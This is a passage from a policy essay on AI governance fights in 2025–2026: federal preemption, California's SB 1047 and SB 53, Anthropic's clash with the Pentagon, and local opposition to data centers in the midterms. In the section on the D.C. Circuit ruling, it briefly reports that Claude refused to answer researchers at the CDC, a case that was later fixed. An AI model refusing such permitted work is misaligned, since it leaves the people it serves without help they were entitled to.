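State officials would have defended their own powers even without a campaign by outsiders. Musicians and child-safety groups may have been pivotal to Blackburn's decision, since they were the people she said she was protecting. It is less clear whether her decision changed the outcome, because other Republicans also opposed the ban and might have defeated it without her.

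### Preemption without Congress

Republican leaders tried again that November. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes their search for support. They planned to put preemption into the annual defense bill, and this time Trump campaigned for it personally. Attorneys general and state legislators sent more letters, and Republicans such as Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected publicly. The bill also needed Democratic votes in the Senate. In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans would look for another place to put the measure.

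Voters had little to do with this defeat either. Party leaders negotiated for a few weeks, so the public had no obvious moment to get involved, and the state officials who had won in July were ready with the same arguments.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued ever since. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the actions that followed the order. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked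 for comments on a statement that federal law already preempts some state AI laws.

None of this had the force of a statute, but it may have had some effect in Colorado, which had passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it once.

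Utah is a clearer example of the White House getting its way. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February, the White House told the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) also reports that Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. It isn't clear how many of those voters cared about AI, but his dispute with the White House evidently didn't keep him from winning.

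ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the association's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The industry's complaint about inconsistent rules is reasonable, especially for small companies that can't afford to study them all. The association also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

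A model with only labs and the federal government in it would have wrongly predicted that preemption would pass. The White House and most of the big companies wanted it, and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, but it still failed. A modeler could add a parameter for how hard it is to pass a bill in Congress, but would have needed to know about the governors and attorneys general to set it.

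Labs kept building more powerful models throughout the fight, and the surviving state laws haven't obviously slowed them down. Someone who wants to predict only the speed of AI development may not need to know who won. But a modeler who cares about what labs have to disclose, or who can sue them, would miss something important by ignoring the fight.

### California's two bills

California's experience supports the argument from salience better. In 2024, the state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe or seriously threatened to.

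OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

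Newsom said the bill could give people a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The threshold does have that weakness. His message also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Culpepper would call this structural power, meaning the influence a company has, even without lobbying, because a government depends on its business and the tax revenue it brings.

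The bill got a lot of press coverage, but few Californians were likely to base their vote on it. Polls for its supporters found large majorities in favor, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, with wording less favorable to the bill, found more opposition than support. When opinion depends so much on a poll's wording, a governor can reasonably guess that voters won't punish him for a veto.

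After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. The group included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped SB 1047's outside audits, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its special liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, other companies opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

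Leicht could cite SB 53 to support his method, since it came from experts, attracted less attention than SB 1047 and became law. Transparency and incident reporting are also what Charbel-Raphael calls "cheap asks", which he thinks campaigners neglect when they hold out for something grander.

The more public fights made this compromise possible, though. The companies had seen from SB 1047 what a stricter law might look like, and Newsom had promised to keep working on the problem when he vetoed that bill. The broad coalition in Washington contributed more, because if the Senate had kept the ten-year ban in July 2025, California would have had to choose between enforcing SB 53 and receiving the broadband money attached to the ban.

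### Blocking a law and agreeing on one

Leicht says opponents defeated the federal bans on state AI laws because they only had to agree on what they disliked. Now that Congress is asking what the rules should be, he argues, they have little in common.

Events in 2026 support him up to a point. In June, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading labs and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates attacked it, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too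 little about the dangers of advanced AI. Then 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, and the coalition was again effective in opposition.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Its ban on additional state requirements for developers would apply in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 does.

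After the midterms, Trahan proposed to turn this limit into a floor, so that federal law would override only state laws that were less protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted the changes. Her new version would also require labs to disclose when they use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

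A federal floor would suit the coalition because its members could keep disagreeing about what states should do. It wouldn't end the arguments, since someone would have to decide whether a law that requires audits but not incident reports is more protective than one that does the reverse. Companies might also face as many different rules as before.

Opponents of preemption agree on more than Leicht suggests. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the bipartisan National Governors Association proposed a division of authority in November. Washington would oversee national and international risks, and states would govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes Fiefia making nearly the same division at a debate in December.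 Butler, a fellow panelist, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. The two differ on details, such as whether states should have any say over catastrophic risks, but differences of this size are normal before people write a law together.

SB 1047 is harder still for Leicht to explain. Actors, AI researchers and lab employees supported a detailed bill on the kind of technical safety question that he thinks broad coalitions handle badly. A small group of safety organisations did most of the drafting and the others endorsed it, so the wider support didn't make the text less precise. The coalition failed because the governor vetoed the bill.

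The other side had a narrow goal and far more money, and it couldn't get a law through Congress either. Blocking a federal law is easier than passing one, because a bill has to get through two chambers and a president. Leicht is right about what the coalition has achieved in Washington so far, but its breadth may not be the reason. The Democratic House that takes office in January 2027 will give the coalition a better chance to write its own legislation, although Trump could still veto it.

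## One lab against one state: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

A model containing only labs and a government is most likely to work for a contract dispute, because a contract needs only two parties. The fight over preemption, by contrast, involved governors, musicians and both houses of Congress. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last limits on how the military could use Claude, its AI model. Anthropic refused, the government punished it, and OpenAI signed a contract of its own.

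### From contract to blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, and the two sides disputed few of its facts. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed even offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or shut down a model the military had installed.

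In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

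Amodei (2026) publicly refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also thought current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He called the Pentagon's two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. So the dispute was less about a planned use than about who would decide which uses were allowed.

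At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

### What a two-player model predicts

Bargaining theory starts with what each side gets if the talks fail. Anthropic would lose up to about $100 million a year from its agreement. It told the court that the full set of punitive measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

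Suppose, as an illustration, that the punishment would cost $3 billion. Let q be the chance that it takes effect and survives in court, g the new business that a refusal would attract, and v the value to Anthropic of keeping its two restrictions, with g and v in billions of dollars. Anthropic should refuse if

v + g > 0.1 + 3q.

If the punishment is certain and no new customers come, Anthropic should refuse only if the restrictions are worth more than $3.1 billion to it. If the punishment has a 30% chance of lasting, they need to be worth only $1 billion, and $500 million in new business would halve that. Courts and customers can therefore affect whether Anthropic should refuse without being players in the game.

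The Pentagon loses less by walking away from Anthropic if a rival lab will take the contract. Anthropic also achieves less by refusing if it cares about how the military uses AI, since the military will get a comparable system anyway. Refusing makes more sense for a lab that cares about what its own model does. Amodei expressed that concern when he said that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk.

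The model correctly predicts that the Pentagon would quickly find another supplier. It explains the punishment less well, because Amodei had offered to help with the switch and the Pentagon still had a use for Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

One explanation is that the Pentagon wanted to deter other labs from asking for restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, concluded that the government was making a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors. This fits a labs-and-states model with several labs and repeated negotiations, in which a government may accept a loss in one negotiation to get better terms in later ones.

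A threat also has to be avoidable by complying if it is to influence its target. Lin read one government filing as conceding that Anthropic would have faced the same measures even if it had accepted the terms on February 27. If so, the threat gave Anthropic no reason to accept. But government lawyers wrote that filing months later, when they were defending the designation as a matter of trust, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The email suggests that Hegseth was pressing for a deal more than he feared sabotage.

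### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the designation and the orders by Trump and Hegseth | April 8: left the designation in force |
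| Ruling on the merits | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains much of the split. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning about the first law without rejecting it. Under the second law, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, whatever the company intended. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,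 had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

The courts disagreed much more directly about motive, which matters for the two-player model. On the appeals court's account, the government was responding to Anthropic's bargaining position, while on Lin's it was responding to Anthropic's appeal to an audience outside the negotiation. Lin found that the private talks had stayed respectful and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also listed the disputed terms, so both motives were probably present. But a model in which the two sides only exchange offers would omit the publicity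 that, in Lin's view, led the government to blacklist Anthropic after the negotiation failed.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but it can't stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Michael said on television on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

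How much of the punishment survived clearly depended on the courts. A modeler could represent them with q without adding a separate plaintiff, since the lab sued on its own behalf. An expert in administrative law could have guessed in February that the broadest measures were vulnerable. Only the assumption that a state acts as one player fails here, because a federal judge blocked what the president had ordered.

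### The letter at Google and OpenAI

Before the deadline, employees at other labs tried to keep the Pentagon from replacing Anthropic with their employers. An open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided* asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to join Anthropic in refusing the two uses. It argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. The signers wanted the labs to stop competing on this point, which would have made losing Anthropic worse for the Pentagon.

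Nearly 900 people had signed by March 2, about 800 of them at Google and 100 at OpenAI. The Google signers were well under 1% of the company's staff. Unlike the OpenAI employees who wrote to their board in November 2023, the signers didn't threaten to leave.

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway, so the employees' letter failed in its main aim. Even if it had succeeded at both companies, the military would still have had a supplier, because Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

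The employees who signed the letter may have influenced what OpenAI was willing to agree to. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says that OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and opposed the designation of Anthropic. The signers would have welcomed all of this. But OpenAI had other reasons to want those limits, including its own doubts about the technology and the risk that the government might someday treat it as it had treated Anthropic, so the match between its policy and its employees' wishes isn't evidence that one caused the other.

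OpenAI's limits were weaker than the summary suggests. Its contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the phrase the Pentagon had wanted from Anthropic, and barred its system from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said its real protection was technical, because it would run the models on its own cloud arrangement, update its safety filters and keep cleared employees involved. This gave OpenAI more ability to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had ever had. Yet the Pentagon had justified blacklisting Anthropic partly by saying the company might disable Claude during a war, which it turned out to be unable to do. The comparison supports Lin's view that the quarrel was largely about public defiance, though the Pentagon could reply that OpenAI had accepted the principle that mattered to the Pentagon.

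### Three days and a new clause

Customers reacted after OpenAI signed. On Saturday, February 28, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often that day as the day before, and that American downloads of Claude rose by about half. These figures cover one day and don't measure how many people canceled a subscription or later came back. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so even a sharp rise in uninstalls could have been a small share of them.

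On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to the contract under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI's stated reason was to make its principles "as clear as possible". It mentioned neither its staff nor its customers, and it said the Pentagon had shared its commitment all along. Altman was franker in a message to employees that he also posted publicly, writing that the company shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on Friday and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

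That admission is better evidence than the timing alone, because it shows that Altman was worried about how people had taken the deal. The first contract also had no specific terms on purchased data, the example Amodei had used in his refusal, but the amendment covered it by name. Public criticism was therefore probably pivotal to the new clause. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much departing users contributed compared with employees, journalists or Anthropic.

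The clause was a small concession, though. The Pentagon already maintained that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, so it gave up little by agreeing to the clause. The words "intentionally" and, in a second sentence, "deliberate" also leave room to argue about Americans whose data an agency collects while looking for someone else. A modeler could have captured the effect reasonably well by assuming that OpenAI wants to avoid bad publicity, which would predict some minor reassurance soon after an unpopular deal.

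Customers downloaded Claude two days after Anthropic's refusal, so the downloads can't have caused it. Amodei might have anticipated the goodwill, but no document or admission suggests that he did. The business customers who contacted Anthropic were mostly worried. More than a hundred companies asked about the government's measures, and Anthropic told the court that they expressed fear and doubt about being associated with it. If Amodei was thinking about revenue in February, these customers probably mattered more to him than people downloading the app.

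### Fifteen briefs against one

Civil society was most active in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic at the main stage of the appeals case and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, former military leaders and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and a teachers' union joined a brief from investors.

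Anthropic lost that case. In California, where it won, Lin cited a brief from 38 people who work on AI as evidence that the punishment would discourage experts from speaking. She also cited one from trade associations whose members were losing contracts. But the government hadn't disputed that the measures would discourage speech, and Anthropic had submitted its own evidence that they would, so she would very likely have reached the same result without either brief. The filings may have helped judges see the case as more than a contract dispute, but there is no evidence that they changed a vote.

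The only brief supporting the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. AFPI says it argued that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the American people. Hegseth had made a similar point against "unelected tech executives" in February. This normative argument for leaving outsiders out has some force, since few people would want a software company to approve each military operation. It is weaker for surveillance. Amodei complained that Congress hadn't yet updated the law for what AI can do, and "all lawful uses" lets the executive branch benefit from that delay. Voters had chosen the president, but neither they nor their representatives had decided whether the government should use AI to analyze the data it can buy about them.

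### The case for courts and commercial interest

You could explain most of this dispute without employees, consumers or campaigners. Anthropic had a large business outside the Pentagon, so it could survive losing the contract. Lin's preliminary injunction came less than four weeks after the designation and kept the wider ban from driving away Anthropic's other customers. OpenAI wanted the military's business and needed a contract it could defend. Government agencies wanted Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Lin cites reports that the NSA was deploying it by April, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a security risk.

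The commercial damage to Anthropic was limited. Its stock market listing on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Government lawyers had already cited Anthropic's growth as proof that the designation hadn't hurt its reputation. Lin rightly gave this little weight, because the growth came after she had suspended the measures. If Anthropic had lost in both courts, the listing might have gone very differently.

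This explanation works better for what happened after February 27 than for Anthropic's decision to refuse. When Amodei refused, he had no injunction, and he faced a threat to billions of dollars in revenue and a rival ready to sign. A lab that cared only about profit would probably have looked for wording like OpenAI's. Anthropic said that dropping the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its staff may have agreed and might have left if Amodei had given in, but the evidence doesn't show that he was responding to them, and the restrictions had been in Anthropic's military terms from the start.

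Race models usually give every lab the same goals. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI claimed the same two red lines, negotiated with the same customer and made opposite choices about the phrase "all lawful". A modeler trying to predict these choices would have learned more from studying how the two companies' leaders thought than from adding the public to the game.

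## Concentrated sites: data centers and the 2026 midterm elections

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because it had other customers, but every lab needs somewhere to put its chips. The concentration of compute is used as a reason to model only a few players, but concentration can also add players, because a data center that uses as much electricity as a small city affects the people who live near it.

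### What a very large site needs

KUT's *Data center 'megasite' is coming to Lockhart* (2025) describes a typical project, a 2-gigawatt campus for cloud computing and AI training that the developer Tract planned to build on 1,500 acres in central Texas. If Tract had spread the same computers over a thousand two-megawatt warehouses, hardly anyone would have noticed them. A developer building on a single site usually has to get the land rezoned, which takes a vote by a planning commission or a council. Cooling the chips takes water, so a city or water authority has to agree to supply it. A utility and a grid operator have to approve the power connection, and state regulators help decide who pays for new power lines. A developer that wants its own gas turbines also needs an environmental permit.

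Each of these approvals is a veto point. Residents can influence them indirectly by packing a hearing, suing, or replacing the officials who vote. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* gives examples. In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar fought a $1.5 billion project until the city removed data centers from its zoning rules. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a data center, and the new board canceled it. In Warrenton, Virginia, residents voted out every council member who had backed an Amazon data center.

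In towns like these, the omitted actors were almost certainly pivotal. Washington can't easily overrule them either, because local authorities make most permitting decisions.

### Counting the blocked projects

Most national figures on this opposition come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs. Fortune (2026) describes 10a Labs as an AI security consultancy, and according to Exponent (2025) it does research for AI companies and other American tech firms. It charges $2,500 for the full version of Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*. The likely buyers are developers and investors who want to know where they will face opposition, so the company benefits if the opposition looks serious. But its analysts, who use language models to help compile the data, work from local news, government filings and petitions that other people can check.

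| Period | Announced value of projects blocked or delayed | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| First report, to March 2025 | $64 billion, of which $18 billion blocked | 6 blocked, others delayed |
| April–June 2025 | $98 billion | 20 |
| All of 2025 | $152 billion or $156 billion | Dozens |
| January–March 2026 | About $130 billion | At least 75 |
| April–June 2026 | $68 billion | 45 |

The 2025 figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which gives both totals for the year without explaining why they differ. The early 2026 figures are from its *Q1 2026* report, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) relays the latest figures. The rows can't be added to get a total because the periods overlap.

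A project counts as blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. It counts as delayed if the developer is behind schedule but still trying. When a company withdraws a proposal and submits a similar one nearby, the tracker treats the second as a new project. In May 2024, Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal near Phoenix, Arizona, after residents fought the rezoning. In August it announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the local mayor's support. The withdrawn proposal still makes up more than three quarters of the value recorded as blocked in the tracker's first report.

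Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming opposition alone, since power supply, incentives and the market also delay projects. The amounts also look smaller beside the $745 billion that Tom's Hardware expects the largest companies to spend on data centers in 2026. That comparison is rough, because a project's announced value covers several years of construction and the companies also build abroad.

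Opposition to data centers spread quickly. Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. By summer the number of groups had leveled off at 843.

### Governor Abbott changes course

Texas has about a quarter of the data center capacity that companies plan to open in the United States by 2030, according to an estimate cited by the Free Press Journal. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had spent about a decade attracting this kind of business. In May 2025 he praised Tract's Lockhart project for the jobs it would create, and that November he called Texas the epicenter of AI development.

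Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) describes how Abbott's tone changed before the midterms. In July 2026, he said it was time to start "pushing back against these AI data centers" proposed for people's neighborhoods. Later that summer he halted new connections to the state's grid and ordered an audit of the projects. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the grid operator finished the audit.

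Critics said the pause had no clear timeline or means of enforcement and exempted most mid-sized projects. The agency also kept issuing some permits. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that the state shut down its automatic permitting system after these permits were discovered by Public Citizen, the consumer group that had campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said he was only trying to protect "his election chances". Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reports that on October 22 she promised to stop all data center approvals until the legislature had passed laws to protect Texans. She defeated Abbott in the election on November 3.

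Abbott's pause looks like an anticipated reaction. He had publicly committed to the opposite policy less than a year earlier, and he changed course before anyone could force him to. In May, Gallup had found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their own community. Hinojosa's accusation is weak evidence because she was running against him, and Abbott is not known to have admitted that he was worried about voters.

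Abbott had another reason to act. More than 200 Texans died after a winter storm in 2021 left them without power, and officials later warned that demand on the grid could double in six years. *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* (O'Donovan) describes a law Abbott signed in June 2025 that lets the grid operator cut power to data centers in an emergency. But fear of losing votes probably explains the timing better, because these worries about the grid were already well known in November 2025, when Abbott was still promoting the industry.

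Ohio provides more direct evidence. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, warned in 2026 that data centers were an "anchor hanging around" the neck of Senator Jon Husted. The committee was describing its own party's candidate, so it clearly expected voters to care about the issue. Husted sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calls the bill a last-ditch effort by Republicans in Congress. The bill failed, and Husted lost the election.

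### Forty-one local votes

Voters in ten states also decided local questions about data centers. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict them, 21 in Ohio, and the industry won only one. Reason, a libertarian magazine, says the industry won two. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites a tracker with 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* mentions 47.

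Some of these counts date from election night, before every result was in. Others probably rest on different definitions of a separate measure. Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four rezonings at once, which would explain how 18 Ohio communities could hold 21 votes.

The measures ranged from permanent bans to advisory votes that only urged officials to act. Eleven of Ohio's were bans, which passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Piqua voted two to one to ban data centers and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta. The village of Perry chose milder rules that require developers to keep their promises about jobs and tax revenue. The industry's undisputed win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public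 hearings before approving large industrial projects.

The local votes are the clearest evidence from the election because they were only about data centers. They don't show how the whole country would vote, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Their effect is also limited, because a city's ban applies only inside the city, and WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that projects with permits will largely go ahead.

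### How much voters cared

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said that AI and data centers were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Together that makes 56%, compared with the 44% of registered voters who had told Pew in the fall that AI was very important to their vote. But the two polls asked different questions, and only the exit poll mentioned data centers. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives the figures for other issues, which put the 56% in perspective:

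| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| Iran war | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

When voters could pick only one issue, few picked AI or data centers. In an October NBC poll, 3% named data centers as the country's most important issue. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 1% said AI and data centers would matter most to their vote for Congress.

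These results are compatible because few people vote on data centers alone, but many include them in a broader complaint about high bills and politicians who do favors for the rich. A candidate who defends data centers might lose these voters even if none of them ranks the issue first.

### The industry's money

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

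Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption. Some of Anthropic's money came with the condition that it not be spent on elections.

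Their biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI safety, and Public First spent even more to support him. Bores lost by about four points. Leading the Future could claim a victory, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. He had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million in support from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so he might have won without Leading the Future's spending.

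In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Before Election Day, Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

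HR NEWS (2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. The Intercept's reporter thinks the networks pulled back once they realised how much the public disliked data centers. If so, this is another anticipated reaction, but donors also often back safe candidates to gain access to the winners, which could explain the spending instead. Either way, politicians who expected the industry to punish its critics now have less reason to fear it.

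### Did data centers defeat anyone?

Republicans lost for many reasons. Compared with 2024, voters under 30 swung 35 points toward the Democrats and suburban voters swung 20. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump. With a swing this large, many politicians who favored data centers would have lost even if data centers had not been an issue.

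Newsweek claims that the members of Congress most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose. It scored every member from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores. But it doesn't report how many of the winners did. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to be boosters even if support for AI had no effect on who lost. Newsweek also says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores. Two out of five is 40%, and Newsweek gets 60% only by counting Graham as a third booster because of her donors.

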